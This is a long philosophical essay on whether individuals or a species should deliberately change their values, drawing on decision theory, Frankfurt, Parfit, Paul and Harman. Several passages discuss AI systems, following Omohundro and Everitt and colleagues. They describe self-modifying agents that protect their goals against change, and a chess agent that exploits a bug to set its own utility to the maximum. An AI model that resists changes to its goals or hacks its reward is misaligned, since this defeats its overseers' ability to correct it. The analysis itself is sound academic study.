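# Should a species change its own values? Reversibility, verification and the change that is itself repugnant

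## What does it mean for a species to change its own values?

A value here means something an agent cares about for its own sake, such as honesty or a friend's company. People get most of their values from inheritance, upbringing and experience, without choosing them. But they sometimes try to change what they care about, and drugs, brain surgery and genetic engineering may one day let them do so far more directly than they can by resolving to change. Philosophers, decision theorists and bioethicists have asked whether a person should do this, and the question is harder when it concerns a whole species.

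Two safeguards come up repeatedly in these discussions. Reversibility means that the earlier values can be restored, and verification means checking that a change did what its makers intended and nothing else important. The two together may not be enough, because a change could be reversible and work exactly as intended but still produce people who would horrify their ancestors.

### Values, beliefs, means and circumstances

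A value change is a change in what an agent cares about for its own sake. Many changes in behaviour look like value changes but are not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff describe a shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing this, she may well switch brands, but she still cares about her teeth as much as before.

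A change of means is just as ordinary. *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), the opening argument of a series on value change, describes someone who likes chocolates and wants a yellow box because he believes it contains some. When he learns that the box is empty, he stops wanting it but still likes chocolates. Circumstances can also change what people do without changing their values. Ammann's example is a person at gunpoint, who acts against values that he still holds.

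Decision theory makes the difference exact. On the standard account, an agent ranks options by their expected utility. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the probability *P* of each possible outcome by its utility *u*, which is how strongly the agent likes it, and adds up the results. A change of belief alters *P*, while a change of values alters *u*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shopper values sound teeth at 10 and the unpleasant taste of fluoride at −1, and thinks her chance of sound teeth is 0.9 with fluoride and 0.6 without. Fluoride scores 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and plain toothpaste scores 6. If she stops believing that fluoride works, both chances become 0.6, the scores become 5 and 6, and she switches. If she still believes in fluoride but cares less about her teeth, so that sound teeth are worth only 2 to her, the scores become 0.8 and 1.2, and she also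 switches. An observer at the shop would see the same purchase in both cases.

That ambiguity once led many economists to doubt that tastes change at all. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, together with changes in prices and income, could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists largely stopped discussing preference change as a result. Philosophers have since returned to the subject. In *Preference Change*, for example, Strohmaier and Messerli ask what such change is and whether decision theory can accommodate it.

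The case against Stigler and Becker is fairly strong. One can always explain a new taste by some deeper one that has stayed the same. If Garry comes to love poetry, one may say that he always wanted pleasure and has found a new way to get it. Ammann objects that this explanation would fit equally well if Garry had taken up jazz, so it predicts nothing about him. Physiological evidence also counts against Stigler and Becker. Sexual behaviour varies with hormones and feeding with blood sugar, and it would be odd to describe a hormone as information about the world. The same is true of most tools a species might use to alter itself. A drug can act on the brain without teaching its user anything. Even news can work this way. A sociable man may lose his taste for company after a letter tells him of a bereavement, although nothing in the letter gave him a reason to dislike parties.

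Ammann names three of the forms that value change can take. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally and gives up meat. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when someone who prizes courage comes to prize compassion too. In refinement, an existing value becomes more exact, as when someone who took honesty to mean never stating a falsehood comes to think that it also forbids misleading people with true statements. Ammann adds the condition that the person's values could have changed in a different way. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or may conclude that only a strong state keeps the peace. If one of these outcomes had been inevitable from the start, it would be better to call it the unfolding of a fixed value than a change of values.

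### Wanting to want something else

The most familiar account of why anyone would want such a change comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. As lecture notes from Pomona College summarize his definitions, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. In *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002), the philosopher Peter Suber gives the example of a drinker who wants a drink and also wishes that she did not want one. The two levels need not conflict. A pianist may want to play, be glad of that desire, and even want the desire to be stronger.

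Frankfurt's example was a drug addict who hates his addiction. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own moved him. Frankfurt contrasted him with an addict who never considers whether he wants his craving, whom he called a wanton. A wanton may have conflicting desires and may reason well about how to satisfy them, but he does not care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt held that someone is a person because he has second-order volitions, meaning that he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act. Merely wanting to have a desire is not enough. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, without wanting to take the drug.

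The drinker's case makes deliberate value change look attractive, because the change would give her the character she wants. A craving is a minor kind of value, but Suber uses "desire" broadly enough to cover values and standards too. But he points out that the power to rewrite one's desires favours the stronger desire, which is not always the reflective one. A drinker whose desire to drink is stronger than her desire to stop would keep the craving, and might even use the same power to remove her guilt. It is also unclear whether second-order desires should win. One exercise in the Pomona notes is to think of someone who would be freer acting on the desires he wishes he did not have. A man whose upbringing has made him ashamed of a harmless pleasure seems to fit.

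Elijah Millgram raises a further difficulty with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A car salesman makes himself like the useless accessories he has to sell. He then loses his job, and the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted. Because he remembers how he acquired the taste, he does not act on it. Millgram concludes that the desire was never genuine, and that a person who chooses a new desire must either forget choosing it or take on the whole web of reasons that normally comes with it.

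### Depth, precision and knowledge

Suber sorts ways of altering oneself by the depth of the change and the precision of the tool. Caffeine makes a shallow change, since it briefly makes a person more alert but leaves the underlying structure of the mind alone. Acquiring a second personality would take a deep change, as would believing whatever one wishes as soon as one wishes it, if that is possible at all. Brain surgery is a crude tool and editing a computer program is an exact one, but either can produce shallow or deep effects. Human beings have long had tools that are crude and deep. Suber's main subject is a future machine that has its own desires and can read and revise its own code, because it would have a tool both deep and perfectly precise.

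Suber's warning applies to people as well. He thinks precise tools will very probably arrive long before anyone knows how to use them, since "manipulating brain components is easier than understanding brains." A machine could probably work out how to enlarge its own memory, but it is hard to see how it could make its jokes funnier without a great deal of trial and error, which in this setting is about as safe as trial and error in brain surgery. One of Suber's imagined machines tries to cure its migraines and ends up compulsively cultivating them. Another hopes to become less narcissistic and ends up willing to use violence for its own ends. Suber allows that either outcome could be an accident or a side effect of an intended change. A precise tool doesn't protect against side effects, since a machine can make exactly the edit it chose without knowing what the edit will do.

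Suber's argument is a forecast without a timetable. Still, Suber identifies a particularly dangerous period, when a person or a species can change almost anything about itself but can predict very little of the result.

### From one mind to a species

A species' values are the things its members care about, since the species has no mind of its own. Nearly all members share some of these values, but many are less widely shared. A species can therefore change its values in two ways. Its existing members may come to care about different things, or new members may be born who care about different things from the start. In the second case, no individual's values have to change. Millgram's difficulty also disappears, because a child born with an engineered taste has no memory of choosing it.

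A species also has no single chooser. The philosopher Lantz Fleming Miller (2015), in *Anticipating the ultimate innovation, volitional evolution*, examines the proposal that human beings should direct their own evolution. He is concerned with making a new species rather than with values as such, but his question about who would choose applies directly to values too. If everyone chooses, more than seven billion people must agree on a programme and carry it out more or less together. If a few leaders choose, they must persuade the rest or overrule them, and a regime that used force to create a gentler humanity would be acting violently from the start.

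Suppose instead that a few hundred colleagues alter their heritable genes and keep their descendants apart for some generations. Miller observes that they would be exerting their will on others, not changing themselves. If they also wanted the work to continue, they would have to design descendants who were bound to continue it, and those descendants would have less will of their own. Lewis had already made the general point in *The Abolition of Man* that man's power to remake himself means "the power of some men to make other men what they please."

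Individuals might also change one at a time, as they pleased. Or millions of separate purchases might together turn the species into something else, without any plan. Miller dismisses this last reading as disingenuous, since nobody would be directing the change. He is right that the species would not be making a choice, but its values would still change, and this may be the most likely way for that to happen.

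Disagreement about values also works differently in a species than in a person. A drinker's craving and her wish to be rid of it belong to one person, who has to live with whichever wins. In a species, the people who want a reform are not the ones who dread it, so if the reformers win, everyone else may lose. Many of those affected do not yet exist, so nobody can ask for their consent.

The routes by which a species' values might change differ a good deal in speed, reach and intent.

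| Route | Speed | Reach | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upbringing and culture | Years to generations | Whole populations, unevenly | Mixed: some teaching and propaganda, much imitation and habit |
| Drugs | Minutes to weeks | Those who take them, often only while they do | Usually to treat illness or alter mood, seldom to alter values |
| Brain intervention | Sometimes immediate | One patient at a time | Deliberate, though effects on values may be accidental |
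| Heritable genes | At least a generation | Descendants who inherit the alteration | Deliberate in the people who make the change, absent in those who inherit it |

Culture changes values slowly, but its effects can be strong. Suber notes that education and habit can entrench ways of thinking so deeply that later education and habit cannot remove them. He leaves open whether to call such changes shallow or deep. Culture also shifts without anyone intending it. Ammann gives the example of contraception, which removed a practical constraint and then changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the position of women. Inherited genes are at the other extreme because a person has no chance to refuse them, whereas a pupil can argue with a teacher and a patient can often stop taking a drug.

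### Three questions for any proposed change

Any proposed value change, however it is made, raises the questions of whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone can check it, and whether its intended result is acceptable. Undoing a change takes a working method and someone willing and entitled to use it, so the back-up copies available to Suber's machines would not guarantee that a change could be undone. Checking has to cover side effects as well as the main effect. A change is repugnant if its *intended* result is abhorrent by the values held before it. Suber worries that a machine might acquire desires it "would originally have found regrettable, harmful, or even despicable", but in his examples this happens by mistake, so those changes are not repugnant in this sense.

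Whether a change is reversible, verifiable or repugnant are three independent questions, as an invented case shows. Suppose a people tired of blood feuds want to remove the desire for revenge. Their scientists first offer a heritable alteration. Long trials have shown that it does only this, and everyone welcomes the aim, but nobody knows how to reverse it in those who carry it. The scientists next offer a pill with the same purpose that wears off within a week, but nobody can test whether it also dulls the wish to see justice done. Finally, they offer another pill that is equally short-lived and whose effects they have measured completely. It removes the desire for revenge by making people indifferent to the murder of their own children, as its designers intended.

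## Why would an agent ever agree to change what it values?

Parents who love their children would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to their children's murder. Their reason seems to apply to almost any change of values, even a mild one. An agent judges its options by its current values, and a future self with different values will probably do less for what the agent values now. The resulting tendency to resist changes to one's goals is called goal preservation. It is an obstacle to any proposal for deliberate value change, because the people who would have to agree have reason, by their present values, to refuse.

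### Gandhi's refusal

The best-known illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. Gandhi does not want anyone to be murdered, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. *Preference stability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, sets out his reasoning. If he takes the pill, he will want to murder people, and so he will do it. More people will then die, which he now regards as bad, so he refuses. The killer he would become might be happy with the result, but that gives the present Gandhi no reason to take the pill.

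The argument depends on Gandhi knowing what the pill does, since he might well swallow it if he mistook it for aspirin. It does not depend on his being good. The article's other example is a machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. It would not make itself stop wanting paperclips, because it expects that fewer would then exist. A committed murderer would have the same reason to refuse a pill that made him gentle, so the argument explains why agents keep their values without showing that those values are worth keeping.

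Computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that similar reasoning would lead almost all self-improving machines to protect their goals. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, explains why self-improvement makes this pressing. A machine that improves its algorithms benefits for the rest of its existence, but if an edit subtly alters its goals by mistake, it may behave badly, by its present standards, for just as long. Omohundro imagines a malicious arsonist changing a book-loving agent so that its goal is to burn books. He therefore expects such machines to study themselves closely and make their goals explicit before they change anything.

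### Three agents that can rewrite their goals

Omohundro's argument is informal, and it leaves open whether a highly intelligent agent could still fail to guard its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines this with a mathematical model. At each step, the agent acts in the world and chooses its utility function for the next step, which can be the one it already has. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1. The agent scores a future by adding up the utilities of all its steps, multiplying each by γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later steps count for less. No future can score more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

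Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but predicts that future as if it would keep choosing the way it does now. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that its changed self will make the later choices.

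The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its designers reward it for winning, but a bug lets it enter a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, that good play earns 0.6 at each step, and that an agent with no interest in chess would earn only 0.1 by the original standard. Playing well forever is then worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. The hedonistic agent enters the command because it expects a utility of 1 at every step afterward, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent assumes it would still play well after entering the command, so both options score 6 and it is indifferent. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for its present move and 0.1 for each later one, so entering the command scores only 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and it keeps its original goals.

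The general results follow the same pattern. For a hedonistic agent, nothing scores higher than switching to a utility function that rates every outcome at the maximum. Everitt and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure, since the agent might afterwards care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score. An ignorant agent may change its goals or damage itself by accident, because it ignores how changing itself will affect what it does later. But if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. The proof is that creating a successor that would choose worse in some situation that could arise scores lower than keeping the present way of choosing, so an optimal agent will not do it. The same reasoning then applies to whatever successor it does create. The agent may still rewrite itself to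 think faster, for example, but not to pursue a different goal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier and weaker version of the result, for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

Everitt and colleagues admit it is nearly a tautology that a realistic agent serves its original goals well. The result is still informative because it shows that intelligence alone does not make an agent preserve its goals. The agent must also foresee what its changed self would do and judge that future by its present values. People often fail to do one or the other. Someone who reasons that he will be happy after a change, whatever he then enjoys, is thinking like the hedonistic agent. Someone who takes a well-paid job without asking what ten years of it will do to his priorities is more like the ignorant one.

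Some philosophers deny that rationality requires even a realistic agent to keep its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) start from the idea that a rational agent takes the means to its goals. If Gandhi drops the goal of preventing murder, he will stop taking the means to it, but it will no longer be his goal. On their view, he never fails to pursue the goal while he has it, so he has not been irrational.

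The obvious reply is that Gandhi still has the goal of preventing murders when he picks up the pill, and swallowing it is a very bad way to achieve that goal. This seems right as a prediction, because if an agent's goals govern its choices, they will also govern its choice about whether to keep them. But in a forum discussion of the paper, one of its authors pointed out that someone who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to become a person who does it, whether or not instrumental rationality requires him to keep his goals. Gandhi's refusal may seem so plainly right because most people share his view of murder. The paperclip machine is a cleaner test, and it is much less obvious that the machine would be making a mistake if it stopped valuing paperclips.

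### When present values favour a change

Hibbard quotes the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who held that a machine able to rewrite itself would alter its utility function only after proving that "the rewrite is useful according to the present utility function." That condition allows more change than it may seem to. Everitt and colleagues make assumptions that rule out most of the cases in which an agent would have reason to change its values. In their model, utility depends on what happens in the world and not on which utility function the agent has, and the world does not react to changes in the agent's values. The agent also starts with one consistent set of preferences. Humans do not fit these assumptions well, and each difference gives them a possible reason to change their values.

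One exception arises because people care about their own desires. If a drinker's wish to be free of her craving for alcohol is stronger than the craving, her present values favour removing it. Omohundro mentions an artificial case of the same kind, an agent whose only aim is to have a stored utility function equal to zero for as long as possible. It does best by replacing its own goal. Omohundro sets the case aside as very obscure, and for machines he may be right. The exception matters much more in people, because so many of them are ashamed of something they want. Gandhi himself, if he had occasional flashes of rage, might gladly take a pill to prevent them.

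Inconsistent preferences can also give an agent a reason to change. Omohundro describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose he starts in Chicago and will pay $100 to move to any city he likes better. He goes to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, and is $300 poorer. Anyone who notices this can keep selling him tickets. By his own standards he would be better off without one of the three preferences, but so far he has no reason to give up one rather than another. If he stops preferring Chicago to Memphis, he will settle in Memphis, whereas if he stops preferring Memphis to New York, he will settle in New York.

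Uncertainty is harder to classify. A woman may be unsure whether fish matter morally. If her only doubt is whether fish feel pain, evidence can settle it without changing her values. But if she is unsure what she cares about, she may agree to settle the question through reflection and experience, without knowing what the answer will be. Her present values allow this because they include a wish to get the answer right. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent without such a wish will try to turn itself into one that no longer learns, if learning would replace its present utility function with a different one.

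Agents also react to one another's values, so an agent can sometimes gain by having different ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he obeys, because they could help the police find him. He therefore takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational. Threats no longer influence him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. But the drug seems to affect the man's reasoning more than his values, since he still says he loves his children while inviting the robber to shoot them.

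A purer case of strategic value change appears in Omohundro's talk, where he credits it to Carl Shulman. An agent comes to value retaliating against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and lets its enemies know. Suppose a peaceful agent would lose 100 in an attack, and enemies who know it will not hit back have a 50 per cent chance of attacking. Its expected loss is 50. If the new value cuts the risk to 5 per cent, and retaliating adds 20 to the loss from an attack, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 120 = 6. The agent is therefore better off changing, even as judged by its old peaceful values. The benefit depends entirely on others being able to tell that the change is real. If the deterrent fails, the agent will add to its own losses by taking revenge that its former self would have considered pointless.

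Payment can work in the same way. Suppose Gandhi wants as few people as possible to die, and a pill would make him somewhat readier to kill. He expects that taking it would lead to one death. In return, someone will pay for medicine that saves two hundred people who would otherwise die. He therefore expects 199 more people to live if he takes the pill, so he should accept the bargain according to the very values it would weaken.

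The bargain remains a good one under a fair amount of uncertainty. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the pill would make Gandhi kill a thousand people instead of one. The expected number of deaths is then (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 1,000, or 1 + 999*p*, which stays below two hundred as long as *p* is less than about 0.2. In theory, the payer doesn't have to be very trustworthy either. If the pill costs one life for certain, even a 1 per cent chance of saving two hundred people saves two lives in expectation. But Gandhi should have the money go directly to someone else, because after taking the pill he may care less about spending it on medicine.

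This calculation will persuade Gandhi only if he cares about the number of deaths. If he cares only about never killing anyone himself, he may refuse however many lives the payment would save. The LessWrong contributor erratio describes a case in which these two aims conflict. Suppose Gandhi is the only person who can kill a researcher about to complete a disastrous artificial intelligence, and he needs the murder pill to do it. He then has a strong reason to take the pill if he wants fewer deaths, but not if he only wants to avoid killing.

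An agent that changes its values for payment or strategic advantage can do so without thinking the new ones are better. The drinker expects to have a better character without her craving, but Gandhi thinks the change will make his character worse and accepts it to save other people. Species could make similar bargains with each other, as the aliens propose in Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide".

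### Paying for one per cent at a time

An agent that would reject a large change to its values may accept it in small steps. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a Gandhi who would refuse a million dollars to become an unstoppable murderer. A buyer then offers him the same sum to take a pill that reduces his reluctance to kill by 1 per cent. He would still be a pacifist by ordinary standards, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, so he accepts, and the buyer makes the same offer again.

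Alexander supposes that the original Gandhi would take five pills for five million dollars and then stop, because he cannot be sure of keeping to his ideals with less than 95 per cent of his original reluctance. But the decision about the sixth pill falls to a Gandhi with 95 per cent of the reluctance, and 90 per cent doesn't seem so terrible to him. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor five points less reluctant than himself, none of them will stop for good, and after a hundred pills he will have a hundred million dollars and no reluctance left.

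A Gandhi who simply plans to stop at five pills is what Everitt and colleagues call an ignorant agent, since he assumes that his present self will still be choosing after the fifth. A realistic Gandhi would foresee that he would keep taking pills, and would refuse the first unless he could bind his later selves. Alexander finds that refusal odd as well, because it gives up a million dollars to avoid a change that might make almost no difference to how Gandhi acts. He suggests that Gandhi set a limit in advance and give himself a strong reason not to break it. Gandhi could swear a solemn oath to stop at five, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth.

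Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, which he describes as an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. In his everyday example, he means to stop playing a computer game at midnight. At midnight another ten minutes seem harmless, and at ten past, so do another ten. If he decides early in the evening that midnight is the limit, he can see the real choice as between stopping then and probably playing all night.

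A fence has to be very reliable if its failure would be disastrous. Suppose the original Gandhi values the five pills and the money together at +5, and the complete slide at −1,000. If *h* is the probability that the fence holds, and the only alternative is the complete slide, the plan is worth 5*h* − 1,000(1 − *h*). That is positive only if *h* is above about 99.5 per cent. An oath may not be that reliable, because once Gandhi has taken the pills, he cares less about what the oath protects than he did when he swore it.

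A population can slide in a similar way even if nobody in it changes his mind. Alexander imagines a country with fifty-one small religions, each with 1 per cent of the people. The other 49 per cent are atheists who hate religion. The small religions dislike one another, so they let the government ban the Taoists, the Sikhs and the Jains. If members of the banned faiths no longer count, the atheists make up 49 of the remaining 97 per cent, a majority, and can ban any religion they like. The religions would have done better to agree at the start to defend one another. Something similar could happen in a species that engineered a few of its children at a time, if those children grew up to vote on the next alteration.

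### Consent at every step

Suber describes how a machine could gradually change its desires without setting out to. It edits its own code in pursuit of some desire and, as a side effect, acquires a different one. It then edits itself in pursuit of the new desire and acquires another, and so on, in a process Suber calls desire surfing. He sees no reason to suppose that all these desires would be acceptable by the machine's earlier standards, but he hesitates to condemn the result. If someone made you vile and made you like it, that would be a horrible imposition. The machine, however, chose every step itself, so in his words "much of our basis for condemning the outcome has evaporated." Suber compares it to people who have become something their younger selves would have deplored, and who conclude that the young do not understand what is worth wanting.

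He requires the machine to consent before each change, because approval given afterwards proves nothing if the change produced it. He also allows outsiders to intervene to protect other people, which is enough to justify stopping Alexander's Gandhi before he starts killing. A fair test of Suber's claim therefore needs a case in which the change can harm only the person who changes. Suppose a violinist sells her love of music in the same way, 1 per cent at a time. She means to stop at five pills but keeps going until she is indifferent to music and does not miss it.

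Suber seems right that nobody has wronged the violinist. An outsider who stopped her halfway would have overruled a competent adult on a matter that was hers to decide. But there are still strong objections to the outcome. At the start she agreed to lose a twentieth of her love of music, and she never agreed to lose all of it. She gave her later consents after the earlier pills had altered her values, so they do not amount to consent by the original violinist, who would have been appalled by the result.

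Suber concedes part of this in a footnote. He says one might treat a machine's later consents as products of mistake or coercion if it desires something only because of amateur surgery it performed on itself under the influence of an earlier desire. This could cover much of desire surfing, since he describes the new desires as side effects. It does not cover Gandhi or the violinist, who know what every pill will do, so any flaw in their later consents is not a lack of information. Alexander's case for a limit holds even if the later consents are sound, because the person who takes the first pill can foresee where the series leads and has reason to prevent it.

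Suber and Alexander disagree less than they seem to, because Suber mainly asks when outsiders may interfere, while Alexander asks what the agent should do before the change begins. Gandhi agrees to the pills and the limit together, while his original values are intact, so nobody else has to judge what is good for him. Suber recognises that people already bind their future selves, for example by creating irrevocable trusts or pouring away all the alcohol in the house, and he calls this self-paternalism. He thinks its justification depends on the person's competence and perhaps on whether people may do things to themselves that they may not do to others.

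Suber, however, objects to letting earlier competent decisions constrain later ones that are just as competent, and a fence is meant to do that. The Gandhi at 95 per cent might complain that a former self has no business controlling him. His complaint is fairly weak, because he holds five million dollars that a prudent predecessor would have accepted only if the pills stopped there, and he has learned nothing about murder that his predecessor did not know.

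The complaint is stronger if the change came through experience. Suber mentions a machine that sets out to find the secret of joy and decides, as some Greek sages did, that tranquillity is better. He reasonably regards this as learning. If the machine had first forbidden itself to lose more than 5 per cent of its interest in joy, it could not have acted on what it learned. A limit therefore makes more sense for a series of pills than for a course of study, although whoever sets it may not know in advance which of the two they are starting.

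If the agent consents at every step, no one has imposed the change on it, but the original agent can still object to where the steps lead, and that objection is a good reason to set a limit before starting. It is unclear whether the original agent's limit deserves to prevail. As Alexander points out, the Gandhi at 95 per cent wants to set his own limit at 90, and he could defend it with the same argument, though the original Gandhi has the advantage of choosing first.

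## Should a change be judged by the old values or the new ones?

The original Gandhi and the Gandhi who has taken five pills disagree about taking the sixth, and each can defend his view by his own values. Settling the dispute requires deciding whose values count. A change could be judged by the values the agent holds before it, the values the agent will hold after it, or some weighting of both. It could also be judged by how it came about, whatever the values are. Most people, for example, trust a conversion that follows years of reflection more than one that follows a head injury.

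### A promise to a younger man

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* contains a well-known example that favours the old values. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

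She refuses, and Parfit approves. On his view, a person's tie to his own past consists of things like shared memories and character traits, so it can be stronger or weaker. The tie between the husband and his younger self has become so weak that she can treat them as different selves. She made her promise to the young man, so the older one cannot release her from it.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that this reasoning also works against the young man. Parfit holds that one self cannot bind another by a promise. If the middle-aged husband is a different self, the young man was trying to give away another person's inheritance. The wife has aged twenty years too, so she may no longer be the self who made the promise. Beck adds that if losing his ideals amounts to the young man's death, it has made his wife a widow. If the change was only partial, the husband still has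 many of the memories and projects of the man she married, and so has some right to release her from the promise.

Beck's objection weakens Parfit's explanation more than it weakens the judgement that the wife should refuse. A simpler explanation would be that the nobleman is one person throughout and made a commitment he should keep. But the judgement may depend on how generous the young man was. Suppose a different landowner fears that age will make him soft, and has his wife promise never to let him give an acre to the peasants. If their poverty moves him in middle age and he asks her to release him, few people would want her to refuse. Yet if old values should prevail because they came first, both wives should refuse. Readers who side with the young socialist probably do so because they think his values were better.

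Judging every change strictly by the old values would also bind adults to what they cared about as children. Ammann mentions a child who wants to be a vet but later comes to care about the arts and wants to be a violinist. Most people wouldn't think the adult needs the child's approval for that change. Sometimes the old values don't cover the case. Ammann argues that people have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they have to form new values. A species deciding whether to give itself an emotion that none of its members has felt might be in that position.

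### Values that nobody has yet

An obvious reason to give the new values weight is that the changed person will have to live with the result. A young man who cares nothing about his old age still seems to have a reason to save for it. Parfit thought that future reasons have authority over present choices, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees that they sometimes do. But it may be very hard to know what the new values will be, or what life will be like for someone who holds them.

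The philosopher L. A. Paul made this difficulty famous in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent or a vampire, that teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way and also change what she cares about. To choose by comparing her two possible lives, the person has to estimate how good each would be for her. She cannot imagine the new life well enough to do this, because she has never experienced anything like it, and she cannot rely on her present tastes, because the experience may change them. She therefore has no figure for *u* to put into the decision-theoretic calculation. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

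Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, replies that it is possible to imagine pregnancy and parenthood. Even if it weren't, she argues, a woman could still choose rationally by relying on what others say about the value of these experiences. That is a good answer for parenthood, because there are so many parents to ask, but the first members of a species to consider a wholly new value would have no one to ask. Harman also discusses the objection that parents' testimony is unreliable because they will be thinking of how glad they are that their children exist.

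### Being glad afterwards

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realises that she will be glad the next day if she works, and concludes that she should. The same reasoning goes wrong for a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. But if she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad of that too. Harman thinks the girl should clearly wait, because her life will go much better if she does.

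Harman traces the mistake to the tempting principle that if a person can foresee that she will reasonably prefer something later, when she is no worse informed and no worse a judge, she should prefer it now. A similar rule for beliefs is plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth does not change over time. But reasonable preferences do change, because people come to love particular children and to have particular characters. The mother's gladness is entirely reasonable, but only because of an attachment the girl does not yet have, so the girl cannot use that gladness to justify her choice.

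A very strong later feeling does not help. Harman imagines a mother of four who is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off, but if she had one, she could not bear the thought of the child not existing. If she decided against it, she would be only mildly glad she had been prudent.

In another of Harman's examples, the choice changes a person's values directly. Someone who doesn't mind being a little lazy and likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Joining would make them tougher and more respectful, and they would come to value both traits. Harman denies that these future values are a reason to join. The recruit would undergo a *self-endorsing change*, a value change that also makes the agent approve of having changed.

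A drug might make people approve of how they had been changed far more reliably than the army does, but the more reliably it did so, the weaker their approval would be as evidence that the change was good. Suppose people think a change is as likely to be good as bad. If they would approve of a good change with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1, their approval raises the chance that it was good from 0.5 to 0.9. If the drug makes them approve in either case, the chance stays at 0.5. Regret would be more informative, because it would show that a change meant to please people had failed in at least that respect.

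The problem also affects governments. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed judging "nudges", which steer people's choices, by whether they leave people better off by their own judgment. *Nudging for changing selves*, by the philosopher Pettigrew (2022), discusses a concern that Paul and Sunstein raised about this test. If a nudge leads someone into a transformative experience, they may approve of the nudge afterwards only because the experience has changed their values.

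Approval can also come from a lack of alternatives. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously adjust to fit what they can get. If a woman who has never been allowed to study says she doesn't want to, her contentment is weak evidence that the arrangement suits her. Elster distinguishes these preferences from learned ones. Someone who has tried both town and country and learned to prefer the country should still prefer it when a house in town becomes available, whereas an adaptive preference for the country would tend to disappear.

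Not everyone who is content in hard circumstances is like the fox in the fable. Harman cites the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who objects to explaining away deaf people's preference for their own lives as sour grapes. Harman agrees that the preference need not be misguided, since deafness may have shaped a person's character and friendships. She also believes, more controversially, that parents of a deaf baby should prefer a cure, but her argument about later gladness does not depend on that belief. The argument shows only that people can reasonably be glad of how their lives have gone even if a different life would have been better.

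### A weighted sum

If the old values can be too narrow and the new ones can approve of almost anything, it is natural to give some weight to each. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) develops this idea. It treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves, with the present self as chief executive. Each self assigns a utility to the life that an option would lead to, and the present self takes a weighted average of these utilities. If she is unsure what an option will lead to, she uses her present beliefs to calculate the expected value of that average.

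Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic offers a woman a treatment that would change her values. If she refuses, her present and future selves will share the same values and both score her life at 10, so the total is 10 whatever the weights. If she accepts, her life scores −5 by her old values and 30 by her new ones. Let *w* be the weight of her changed future self and 1 − *w* the weight of her present self, leaving her past selves out. Accepting is then worth

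−5(1 − *w*) + 30*w* = 35*w* − 5.

This is more than 10 if *w* is greater than 3/7, or about 0.43. She refuses if she judges by the old values alone, which sets *w* at 0, and accepts if she judges by the new values alone, which sets it at 1.

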